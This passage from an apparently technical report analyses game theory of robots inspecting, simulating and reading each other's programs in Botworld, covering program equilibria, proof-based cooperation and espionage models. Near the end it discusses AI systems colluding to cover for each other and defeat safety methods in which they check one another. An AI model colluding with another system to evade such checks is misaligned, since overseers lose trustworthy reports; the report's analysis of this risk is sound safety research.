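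Lowering *c*, what the watcher loses by inspecting, therefore makes ambushes rarer but doesn't change how often the watcher inspects. The watcher has to inspect just often enough that the armed robot does no better by ambushing than by staying peaceful, and that rate depends on the armed robot's payoffs, which don't include *c*. The rate of ambushes depends only on the watcher's payoffs, so if the loot rose from 20 to 30, the watcher would inspect 75% of the time but ambushes would be no more common.

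A second kind of equilibrium involves no trust. If the watcher expects an ambush with probability at least 1 − *c*/5, it leaves without looking, and the armed robot gets 10 whatever it had planned. Reducing *c*, the payoff lost by inspecting, doesn't remove this equilibrium, even at *c* = 0.

In Botworld itself the armed robot can tell whether the watcher has looked, so its program can contain the rule "stay if inspected, strike if not". With that rule it gets 15 against a watcher that looks and 20 against one that trusts, and neither constant peace nor constant ambush ever does better. A watcher that expects this rule should never trust, and should inspect every time if *c* is less than 5. The armed robot then always keeps the peace, and the watcher gets 15 − *c* instead of 15 − 1.5*c*. By this calculation, visible inspections are twice as frequent as secret ones.

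A spy that uses what it has secretly learned may also give itself away. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), acting boldly on what it has heard exposes the spy. Holding back makes the target less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes bold action more tempting later.

### Paying to simulate another player

Much of this pattern holds well beyond the two-robot cell. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do, including the result of any randomizing, and then play its best reply. The other player can't react to the simulation.

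In the main example, Alice can entrust her $100,000 savings to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If the company has told it to steal, Alice loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. Before deciding, Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant.

Without simulation, Alice walks away. If she can simulate the company, there is an equilibrium in which it chooses theft 7% of the time, and she simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without simulating. The 7% is the cost of simulating divided by the $100,000 that a warning would save her, just as the watcher's *c*/10 is the cost of inspecting divided by the 10 it saves by leaving. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she walked away, and the company is $25,000 better off.

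To generalize this, Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information as the simulator's best average payoff when it knows the other player's action, minus its best average payoff when it doesn't. If the simulator simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, this value must equal the cost of simulating. When that cost changes slightly, the simulator's probabilities stay the same and the other player's change linearly. The equilibrium changes form at only a finite number of costs.

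They also prove that any equilibrium in pure strategies remains an equilibrium when simulation becomes possible, unless the act of simulating itself adds to a player's payoff. In such an equilibrium, the player already knows what the other will do, so it gains nothing by simulating. A watcher and an armed robot can therefore remain stuck in mutual distrust even when looking is free.

Simulation helps both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one can't trust the other. The exact condition is that the player who may be simulated could publicly commit to one action and so make both better off than in any equilibrium without simulation. If simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and the simulator's choice between equally good replies never affects the other player's payoff, the game has a new equilibrium that both prefer to all the old ones. The watcher's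 game meets the condition, since a commitment to peace would raise both payoffs from 10 to 15. The high-gain cell doesn't, because peace is already an equilibrium there.

In other games, simulation can do harm. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator. It can also hurt both players. In one example, a joint business would earn each partner 100, and one partner protects the profits with a password. If the other could cheaply simulate the choice of password, it would steal the profits, so the first partner refuses to join and neither earns the 100.

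In some games, both players do best when the simulator gives up some payoff to simulate, but not so much that simulating is never worthwhile. Kovařík and colleagues found that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game is co-NP-hard, so a fast method that works for all games is unlikely to exist.

### When being read is an advantage

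Being able to read another agent can even harm the reader. *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example with two firms that choose how much to produce. If neither can see the other's choice, each earns 6. If the second firm can see what the first has done, the first commits to a larger output and earns 7, while the second has to cut back and earns 2.

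Watching hurts the second firm only because the first firm knows about it. If the first firm thinks the chance of being watched is at most 2/3, it keeps to the smaller output and both firms still earn 6.

The first firm's advantage is a Stackelberg advantage, which a player gains by moving first in full view of the other. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the second player's observation of the move eliminates this advantage.

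If the follower is certain what the leader has done, it will dismiss any contrary signal as a mistake, so the leader gains nothing from being seen. The watcher has the same problem if its copy may contain errors. If it were sure of peace, it would ignore a warning, and the armed robot could ambush it safely.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) points out that this argument works only for pure strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg result when the noise is small. In it, the leader occasionally does something else, which gives the follower a reason to watch the signal. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to more players and shows that, for almost all payoffs, they can still come close to at least one outcome of the noiseless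 game when the noise is small.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. There were 20 leaders and 20 followers at each level of noise, and each played five rounds against changing partners. When 1% of signals were wrong, the number of leaders who made the committing move rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that no leader will make this move, so the evidence favours van Damme and Hurkens, at least for players with some practice. (With perfect signals the number went from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller put down mainly to boredom.)

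A small penalty for looking can have the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that in many standard games, a follower that incurs a small penalty for seeing the leader's action ends up with the same payoff as if it couldn't see it. The leader's advantage returns if the players are not fully rational.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute both results to the fact that the follower learns nothing by watching a leader whose action it already knows. Looking is useful only if the leader randomizes its actions or the follower is unsure what the leader wants. The suspicious high-gain robot is unsure what its rival wants, and the watcher's rival randomizes. They argue that in practice, players almost always have some doubt about each other. This seems right, and such doubt would be especially hard to rule out among robots built by different players.

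### Acting on a doubtful report

Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, studied games in which one player, the spy, can buy noisy information about the other's plans. When each player has two actions, the spy buys the same information whatever the price, unless the price is so high that it buys none. It also acts on that information as if it were certainly true.

In the watcher's game, leaving after every warning can be rational even when many warnings are false. Suppose the watcher's reading is right 90% of the time and lowers its payoff by 1. The armed robot now plans an ambush about 16% of the time and the watcher inspects about 59% of the time, which keeps each indifferent between its options. Although 37% of warnings are false, the watcher leaves after every one, because leaving brings it 10 and staying would bring only 5.6 on average.

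Noise, like the resources used in looking, makes looking less worthwhile. Even if looking used no resources, a watcher with 90% accuracy would face an ambush about 5% of the time. If its accuracy were below 2/3, it couldn't deter ambushes even by looking every time.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Solan and Yariv (1998) applied espionage to the chain-store model, in which a firm considers entering a market where an established firm can respond with a price war. The war would cost the established firm more than sharing the market, so its threat to fight is not believable. Spying can make the threat believable, because an entrant that finds plans for a war will stay out. If spying is cheap enough, some established firms plan to fight and others plan to share.

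The 2004 paper adds that entrants in this model spy if and only if the target's ability to commit in advance would change the payoffs. A robot in Botworld might likewise gain from having a threatening program that others can read.

### Intelligence before a strike

The watcher can only leave, but a country that spies on a suspected weapons programme can also bomb it. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, modelled a weak country that secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb and a strong country that wants to attack only if there is one. Both countries know how likely the strong country's intelligence system is to be right. A weak country without a bomb can prove it by opening its facilities, but some governments would rather be attacked than do so. The model extends an unpublished 2009 paper by Biran and Tauman, in which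 the weak country could not open its facilities.

In the numerical example, the weak country gets 1 if it has a bomb that is left alone, 0 if its bomb is destroyed, 0.15 if it has no bomb and is not attacked, and 0.1 if it has no bomb and is attacked. The strong country gets 1 if there is neither a bomb nor an attack, 0.7 if it destroys a bomb, 0.2 if it attacks when there is no bomb, and 0 if it leaves a bomb alone. There is a 90% chance that the weak country is the kind that never opens its facilities. The other kind loses 0.015 if it opens them.

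| Accuracy of the intelligence | Chance that the weak country builds | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| No intelligence | 48% | 81% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% |
| 95% | 6% | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Jelnov and colleagues work through the case of 80% accuracy. The figures for no intelligence and for 95% accuracy are this report's own calculations from their model. Mediocre intelligence makes the weak country more likely to build, because it hopes a false report will protect it. Good intelligence deters the weak country from building, so the strong country has little reason to attack.

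When reports are 80% accurate, the strong country always attacks after a report of a bomb. It also attacks 37.5% of the time after a report of no bomb, even when that report is correct. This is reasonable because a weak country that refuses inspection is so likely to have built a bomb that the chance is still 53% after a report of none.

The strong country stops attacking after reports of no bomb once the reports' accuracy reaches (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r* + *w*), where *r* is the weak country's payoff from a mistaken attack and *w* is its payoff from having no bomb and being left alone. With these payoffs, the threshold is about 86%. Jelnov and colleagues give 81.8%, apparently because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the rest of the example. Above the threshold, the strong country sometimes doesn't attack even after a report of a bomb, because bombs have become so rare that the report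 may well be false.

Better intelligence also benefits the country under surveillance. A weak country that never opens its facilities gets an average payoff of 0.105 if the strong country has no intelligence, 0.125 if the intelligence is 80% accurate and 0.148 if it is 95% accurate. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that it might be wise to leak information to the enemy. The benefit depends on the weak country knowing how good the intelligence is, because intelligence it doesn't know about can't deter it.

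It relies even more on the strong country having no predatory motive. That country would leave a neighbour alone if it could be sure the neighbour was harmless. A high-gain robot has the same preference, but a low-gain robot does not.

### A reader with a weapon

Suppose that in the low-gain version one robot can inspect the other before either acts, with no deduction from its payoff, and can also destroy it. The other robot can't read anything. If the reader sees that the other robot is going to stay, it would get 15 by staying too and 20 by attacking, so it attacks, and the reading has only removed the risk.

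The other robot therefore has no reason to plan on peace, which would bring it 0. It gets 10 if it plans to leave, and also if it plans to strike, because the reader finds out and leaves. Both robots end up with 10, the same as when neither could read the other.

The unarmed watcher did better than this. With secret inspections that took 1 off its score, it got 13.5 and its companion got 15. The reader would gain 3.5 by giving up its weapon, even if its inspections also stopped being free. But every robot in Botworld has the Destroy command and can't get rid of it. A reader can at most run a program that never uses the command, and the other robot has no reason to trust that program without being able to read it.

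## Working out what changes when each can read the other's program

Each player now submits a program. Before either robot acts, each program receives the other's text, then chooses to stay, destroy or leave. The players can't intervene after submitting their programs. As before, the results for the two-robot cell are calculated from its payoffs.

### A program that recognizes itself

In the low-gain version, two blind robots got 10 each, and so did an armed reader and its companion. Two robots that can read each other can get 15 each if both run this program:

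- If the other program's text is identical to this one, stay.
- Otherwise, leave.

When both players submit this program, the texts match and both robots stay. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs by a single instruction, the other robot detects the mismatch and leaves. A robot whose companion leaves gets 10 whatever it does, so any change lowers the player's payoff from 15 to 10. The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium.

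Attacking a robot that stays is still worth 20, but this robot stays only with its own copy, and the copy doesn't attack. A player that switches from Stay to Destroy is no longer a copy, so its companion's choice changes too. That wouldn't happen if the robots couldn't read each other's programs.

Each agent must be able to read the other's program before either can attack. In Botworld, two robots that meet as strangers would first need a step to inspect each other, and a robot that used that step to destroy the other would get 20.

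The second line of the program could be "destroy" instead of "leave". A player who deviated would then face an attack and could do no better than leave and get 10. That is also the most a deviator can get when the fallback is "leave", so the two deter equally well. They differ when a robot makes a mistake. Suppose A wrongly sees a mismatch while B reads correctly and stays. If A's fallback is to leave, both get 10, so each loses 5. If it is to destroy, B loses 15 and A gains 5. The combined loss is 10 in both cases, but under "destroy" the robot that misread gains, so its player has little reason to make it read more accurately.

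### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz (2004) named the setting in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be read and compared with other files. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace the setting back to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld says the early papers all found the trick of cooperating with an exact copy of one's own program.

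Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions.

- It is feasible, meaning that some choice of strategies produces it, with each player randomizing independently.
- It is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player that makes its best reply: the minimum, over the others' strategies, of the maximum over the player's own actions.

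The theorem also covers only programs that always finish running. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz ensured this by allowing only "loop-free" programs. These programs may still randomize while they run.

In the two-robot cell, the minimax payoff is 10. A robot can always get 10 by leaving, and its companion can hold it to 10 by leaving first. So every feasible pair of payoffs of at least 10 each is a program equilibrium, including peace at 15 each and leaving at 10 each.

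Some hostile outcomes qualify too. Suppose A destroys B a fifth of the time and otherwise stays, while B always stays. A gets 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 16 on average, and B gets 0.8 × 15 = 12. Two programs can support this outcome if each plays its part when the other's text is the agreed one and leaves otherwise. B's player accepts the risk that its robot will be destroyed because any other program would bring it at most 10. A's player would like to attack more often, but B's program would detect the altered text and leave. The same method supports attacks up to a third of the time, at which point A gets about 16.7 and B gets 10.

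The high-gain version also has an equilibrium in which A destroys B half the time. A gets 21 and B gets 11, so both do worse than under peace, which would give each of them 22. A still can't gain by switching to a gentler program, because B would see that the text had changed and leave, and A would get 10. Peace is therefore only one of the possible equilibria when each agent can read the other's program.

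These hostile equilibria need random digits, which a Botworld player has to load in advance. A's player could load digits that always mean "attack", and B couldn't distinguish this from bad luck. To prevent this, each player can load a number from 0 to 4 without seeing the other's, and A attacks when the sum is a multiple of five. If either player picks at random, the chance of attack is a fifth whatever the other picks. B's program can then read both numbers and work out whether it is about to be destroyed. Even if it is, it has to stay, because A would have walked away from a program with an escape clause.

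### Programs that look for a proof

Comparing the text of two programs is a fragile way to recognize a player who would cooperate. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while another writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The programs follow the same rule, but both defect because their texts differ. An extra space would have the same effect. In the cell, if two players both wanted peace but wrote their programs separately, both robots would leave.

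A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does. Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied agents that decide by proving things about each other in formal logic. These agents can search through proofs of any length, so no physical computer could run them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that an agent with a limited search can cooperate in the same way. Adapted to the cell, its program is as follows:

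- Search every proof of up to *k* characters for a proof that the other robot will stay with this one.
- If the search succeeds, stay. Otherwise, leave.

If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can destroy this robot while it stays, because it stays only if it has proved that the other robot will stay. A player facing it can therefore get at most 15. If two copies stay with each other, they are in equilibrium.

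Both copies find the proof and stay, as long as *k* is large enough. It is hard to see why, because each copy will stay only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and reports that every one of them either expected the searches to fail or gave an invalid argument that they would succeed.

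The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true" can also prove *p*. Let *p* be the statement that both robots stay. If *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters, both searches will find it and both robots will stay. The proof system can prove this from the program alone.

The next ingredient is a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians have a standard method for constructing. Call it *L*:

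*L*: "If *L* has a short proof, both robots stay."

The argument then runs like this.

1. Suppose *L* has a short proof. The system can check that proof line by line, so it can also prove that *L* has a short proof.
2. The system now has a proof of *L* and a proof that the condition in *L* holds. Joining them gives a proof that both robots stay. It is longer than the proof of *L*, but still within *k* characters.
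3. Both searches find this proof, so both robots stay.
4. Steps 1 to 3 have shown that if *L* has a short proof, both robots stay. But that is exactly what *L* states, so they amount to a proof of *L*.
5. This proof of *L* is itself short. By step 4, both robots stay.

Critch's contribution was to track the lengths of the proofs. The argument in steps 1 to 3 is the same for every large *k*, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular *k* adds roughly as many characters as it takes to write *k*. The limit on proof length grows much faster than that, so the whole proof fits once *k* is large.

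Critch also proved that the two programs need not be copies. If each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, both will cooperate, provided their proof-search limits are high enough and increase fast enough with the length of the opponent's program. The players could even write them in different programming languages.

### How trust and caution go wrong

A small change to the program's wording can reverse the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the program above "defect unless proof of cooperation" and compare it with "cooperate unless proof of defection". In the cell, the second program stays unless it can prove that the other robot will leave. Two copies of it both leave, even though it looks more trusting. The argument above also works with "leave" in place of "stay", so each robot proves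 that the other will leave, and therefore leaves.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved an open problem by showing that when the cautious program meets the trusting one, the cautious program defects and the trusting program cooperates. The argument uses symmetry. In the paper's proof system, the names of the two actions play identical roles, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in the cautious program gives the trusting program. Whenever one program's proof search succeeds, the other's mirror-image search therefore succeeds too, and the two programs must take opposite actions. Since the cautious program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

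In the cell, this is harmless if both programs use Leave as the alternative to Stay, because both robots get 10. If they use Destroy, the cautious robot destroys a companion that was going to stay, and gets 20. The result depends on the symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues built into their system, so a system that treated the two actions differently might produce a different outcome.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in earlier work by Critch and colleagues, which described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. Critch and colleagues said this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but by Löb's theorem it defects against everyone.

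Because intuition is unreliable here, Duclaux and colleagues had their proofs checked by Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code. Lean accepts only valid steps, so this doesn't weaken the results, but a reader must still trust the ten definitions on which the code rests. In doing so, they filled a gap in Critch's argument, which had assumed that a proof system can verify its own proofs efficiently. They proved a weaker bound for their system, under which the length of the verification may grow with the sixteenth power of the proof's length, and showed that this bound is enough.

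Some pairings remain undecided. Consider a program that stays with everyone except one particular program, which it recognizes by its text. It stays with the cautious robot because its own search for a match fails. The cautious robot stays in return only if it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that a search of the same size fails. Nobody knows whether so short a proof exists, because that depends on an open problem in logic about how long a proof must be for a system to show that it contains no contradictions up to a given length. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 and reduced the other nine to either-or statements of this kind.

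This gap affects Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot, the most predatory of the proof-based programs. The cautious robot gets 15 from a companion that always stays, though destroying that companion would earn it 20. PrudentBot exploits such companions. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other will cooperate with it and that the other would defect against an unconditional defector. A robot built this way, with Destroy as its fallback, would destroy defenceless robots and cooperate with those that can defend themselves. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot works as intended. In the bounded version that Duclaux and colleagues built, whether two copies cooperate depends on the open problem.

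### Programs that run each other

It may be impossible to prove anything relevant about a large neural network, so Cooper and colleagues prefer programs that run their opponent to see what it does. But if both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and the robots never act.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program occasionally act without looking. For the two-robot cell, it would be:

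- With a small probability ε, stay.
- Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its opponent, and do whatever it does.

Let ε be 0.1, and suppose A draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.62. That is above 0.1, so A runs a simulated B. The simulated B draws 0.35 and runs a simulated A, which draws 0.81 and runs another B. This last B draws 0.04, which is below 0.1, so it stays without running anything. Each program in the chain then copies the one it ran, so the real A stays too. The real B runs its own chain and reaches the same result. A chain contains nine simulations on average, and fewer than 1% of chains contain 44 or more.

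Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program simulates the earlier rounds instead of playing them.

To test whether peace is stable, suppose B's player submits a program that always destroys. A stays without looking 10% of the time and is killed. The rest of the time it sees the attack coming and attacks as well, and both die. B averages 2. Suppose instead that B attacks with probability *x* and otherwise stays. B can't behave better while A is simulating it, because it can't tell a simulation from the real encounter. A therefore stays with probability 1 − 0.9*x*, and B gets

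(1 − 0.9*x*)(15 + 5*x*),

which is highest at *x* = 0. Occasional attacks don't pay either.

A gentler program might leave after seeing an attack instead of attacking in return. B would then get 10 + 5(1 + *x*)(1 − 0.9*x*), which reaches a maximum of 15.014 when *x* is 1/18, so peace is not quite an equilibrium anymore. An attack on a robot that stays adds 5 to B's payoff, and A's departure takes away 5, but A looks only 90% of the time. The two fallbacks deterred equally well when robots compared texts because a deviation was certain to show. If deviations can go unnoticed, the penalty has to be slightly larger than the gain from attacking. With ε at 0.1, A can deter attacks by destroying after one in eighteen of those it foresees and leaving after the others.

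With three robots, Oesterheld's program may never finish. Each simulation would run two others 90% of the time, starting 1.8 new simulations on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs share. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the count is three, so the program acts as if it were in the fourth round of a repeated game. To find out what happened in round one, it runs everyone's program on the list with the first three numbers removed. That list starts with 0.04, so the programs act immediately. Removing two numbers gives round two, and removing one gives round three. The program then chooses its move based on all three rounds.

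If the programs also store results to avoid repeating work, the expected running time is finite. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs of this kind can achieve any feasible payoffs in which every player gets more than its minimax payoff. The theorem covers any number of players and allows their random choices to be linked.

Without the shared list, simulation can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the loot gets 14 and leaves any who cooperate with nothing. Any two pirates can together hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with the loot three times in four, according to a random number that the other programs reuse whenever they simulate it. Each of the other programs then detects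 the theft in only three-quarters of its own simulations, and the two don't always detect it together. Whichever punishment they choose, the first pirate averages at least 10.66 pieces, which is more than the 10 he would get by cooperating.

The same problem would arise in Botworld if the robot to be punished had a shield, because two punishers would have to strike together to destroy the robot at once.

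### When only part of the program shows

All these results assume that each robot sees the other's whole program. Suppose instead that each robot in the low-gain cell has a probability λ of seeing the other's program, and stays if it sees nothing. A player who submits an attacking program gets 20 if the other robot doesn't see it and 10 if the other robot sees it and leaves, for an average of 20 − 10λ. Peace then holds only if λ is at least 1/2. If the other robot destroys instead of leaving when it sees the attacking program, the attacker averages 20(1 − λ), and peace holds when λ is at least 1/4. In either case, a small probability of seeing the other's program isn't enough to keep the peace in a single meeting.

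In 1989, the economist Akihiko Matsui studied repeated games in which one player's whole strategy may, with a small probability, leak to the other, who can then revise its own. He found that even a slight chance of a leak rules out inefficient equilibria. Roughly, this is because a player can include in its strategy an offer of cooperation that only someone who had read the strategy would know how to accept. The player loses almost nothing by including the offer, and both players gain if the strategy leaks.

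Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass use a model with no leaked text. Their players are "translucent", meaning that each believes the others might notice and respond if it changed its plan. A low-gain robot that intends to stay will do so if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its companion would sense a planned attack and leave. The arithmetic is the same as for the leak, but λ is now the probability the robot assigns to its companion sensing an attack that the robot never actually plans. Critch and colleagues consider translucency a more realistic picture of human institutions than full visibility. But they note that the results assume common knowledge that everyone is rational and would be rational even in situations that don't arise, an assumption present-day systems may not meet.

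Duclaux and colleagues model partial visibility more generally. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A rule fixed in advance determines the belief from the opponent's actual program. If the rule gives the same belief for every opponent, the players are playing the original game. If it always identifies the opponent, they have full visibility.

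Two theorems apply between these extremes. Under the first, any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, meaning one in which nobody randomizes, survives whatever the rule, so the low-gain robots can still both leave. The second applies when both players have what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations. A player has these if, whatever program it starts with and whatever it might learn about its opponent, it can switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. The only outcomes of pure program equilibria are then the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. This rules out peace in the low-gain cell but not in the high-gain cell, where peace never depended on the players reading each other's programs.

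Tests of behaviour can fail if a robot's owner knows which situations the other side has tested, because the robot can then behave perfectly in those and do anything in the rest. A robot could therefore reveal a great deal about itself without making its promises any more credible.

To find out how much visibility is enough, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got −1. They measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. Each program also had a level of caution, which was how probable it had to think it was that its opponent was one it would cooperate with before it cooperated.

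With caution at 0.8 and information based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. With caution at 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information came from the text of the programs. With caution at 1, cooperation required full transparency. In the two-robot cell, the payoffs would determine the right level of caution. A low-gain robot choosing between staying and leaving should stay if the chance of attack is at most 1/3, which corresponds to a caution of 2/3. For a high-gain robot, the figure is 5/11.

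The thresholds may be sharp partly because the set of programs is small. They also depend on what one assumes about the pairings that logic leaves undecided. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the difficult proofs don't fit within the limit. When they assumed the opposite, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. They leave open whether more transparency always enlarges the set of possible outcomes.

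Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AI systems as a danger, because some safety methods have the systems check or argue against each other, and these methods fail if the systems collude. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. The visibility that keeps two robots from fighting would also help two inspectors cover for each other. The experiments suggest that a designer who wants honest reports should limit what the systems can learn about each other.

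### Which equilibrium, and what makes it binding

When a theory permits so many equilibria, it is hard to predict which one will occur. In the low-gain cell, A's player prefers 16 for itself and 12 for B, and B's player prefers the reverse. If each player submits the program for its preferred outcome, both robots detect a mismatch and get 10 each.

In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says the players can sometimes talk first and agree on a program. He thinks this is much harder if they write complicated programs independently and at different times. If the programs are based on proof or simulation, the players don't have to agree on the exact text, but they must still agree on what counts as cooperation. Oesterheld also concedes that nobody has turned the idea of a robust program into a formal solution concept, so the theory doesn't yet provide a general reason for players to prefer a robust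 equilibrium to a fragile one.

Evolution might help select among the equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. With full transparency, their eight programs have equilibria in which everyone cooperates, equilibria in which everyone defects, and one in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those with a library of ten programs. This is encouraging for peace, but the test was easy because none of the programs was built to hold out for a larger share, as A's program does when it demands 16.

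The other long-standing objection is that the programs have to be binding. Once a low-gain robot has established that its companion will stay, it would get 20 by destroying the companion. Critch imagines two of the cautious programs on separate computers, about to print their answers at the same moment. If one has just proved that the other will cooperate, changing its own answer could not affect the other's, so nothing seems to stop it from defecting.

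Critch replies that no program can achieve that result. A program that defected at the last moment would have been a defecting program all along, so the other program would have found no proof that it cooperates. The argument seems right about programs, but it doesn't apply to a player who can replace the program after the other side has read it.

People often make conditional commitments like this outside computing. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a contract, in which each side's commitment to honour the terms depends on the other's. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. When all sellers make this promise, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each of them, so here too the cooperation comes at the expense of others, in this case customers.

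Botworld's rules make programs binding, because players can't intervene once the game has begun. A robot can rewrite its own program during the game, but another robot that has read its whole memory could, in principle, foresee the rewrite.

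## Checking that a program will do what it appears to say

A copy of a robot's memory is only a list of instructions and data. The reader still has to work out, in time to use the answer, which command the robot will issue. The statements about Botworld here are deductions from the code Soares published.

### Whether the question has an answer

Some questions about programs have no general method of solution, however fast the reader's computer is. The best known is whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever, which is called the halting problem. Suppose a checker always answered this question correctly. One could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "it will finish" and stopping if the answer is "it will run forever". The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The argument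 goes back to Alan Turing in 1936.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do, not how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it. "Never destroys a robot that stays" is such a property.

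Many programs are still easy to check, such as one whose only instruction is to stay. But a checker that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give no answer, and a robot that relies on it needs a rule for those cases.

Botworld avoids the halting problem because a robot's processor executes only a fixed number of instructions per step. An unfinished program pauses and resumes in the next step, so a reader can learn a robot's next command by following at most that many instructions. Whether a robot will ever attack can also be determined in principle, because registers have size limits and a finite world without chance must eventually repeat itself. But a single register with a size limit of 100 can hold about 10⁵⁷ different contents, too many for anyone to work through.

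### Whether there is time to find it

Suppose A and B can each execute 1,000 instructions per step, and B needs all of them to choose its next command. A has just inspected B and has 1,000 instructions to predict that command and choose its own. To follow B's program safely, A must treat it as data, which means finding each instruction, working out which register it refers to, and updating A's own record of that register. If this takes 50 instructions for each of B's, A gets through only 20 of B's 1,000. The 50 is only an illustration, but even if A needed just one instruction for each of B's, it would have none left to write its own command.

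No forecasting routine, however clever, can predict every robot of the same speed and leave time to act on the forecast. Suppose A had such a routine. B could run the same routine on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted, which would make the forecast wrong. B would have time to do this because acting against a forecast takes no longer than acting on it. A can still predict B if A's processor is much faster or B's program is short.

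A robot that runs out of time stays where it is and can still be attacked. This happens because Botworld clears the register that holds a robot's command after each reading, so a robot that is still calculating has no command to give. The other robots can't tell that it ran out of time, because the list of actions shows the same entry for a robot that gave no valid command as for one that passed deliberately. A careful program would therefore write "leave" in the register first and replace it if the calculation finishes.

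A could also spread the calculation over many steps, but B would be acting in the meantime. If A needs 50 instructions to work through one of B's, A wouldn't find out what B was going to do in the second step until about fifty more steps had passed.

### Whether the copy is out of date

Version 1.1 of Botworld, described in *Exploring Botworld*, divides each step into an environment phase, when commands take effect, and a computation phase, when the robots run their programs. If robot A inspects robot B, the inspection happens in the environment phase, so A's copy shows B's memory as B left it after its previous computation. B then computes again before its next command, with input showing that A has inspected it.

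If A finds a plan to stay in B's register, A learns only what B had planned before the inspection. B might follow the rule "stay if inspected, strike if not" or its reverse. To find out what B will do now, A has to run B's program with the inspection as an input, rather than just read B's memory.

A can keep its copy up to date as long as B stays in the same square and inspects nobody, since everything in B's input is then public. Each step requires another full simulation. Once B inspects a third robot, B's input contains that robot's memory, which A doesn't have, so A must inspect B again.

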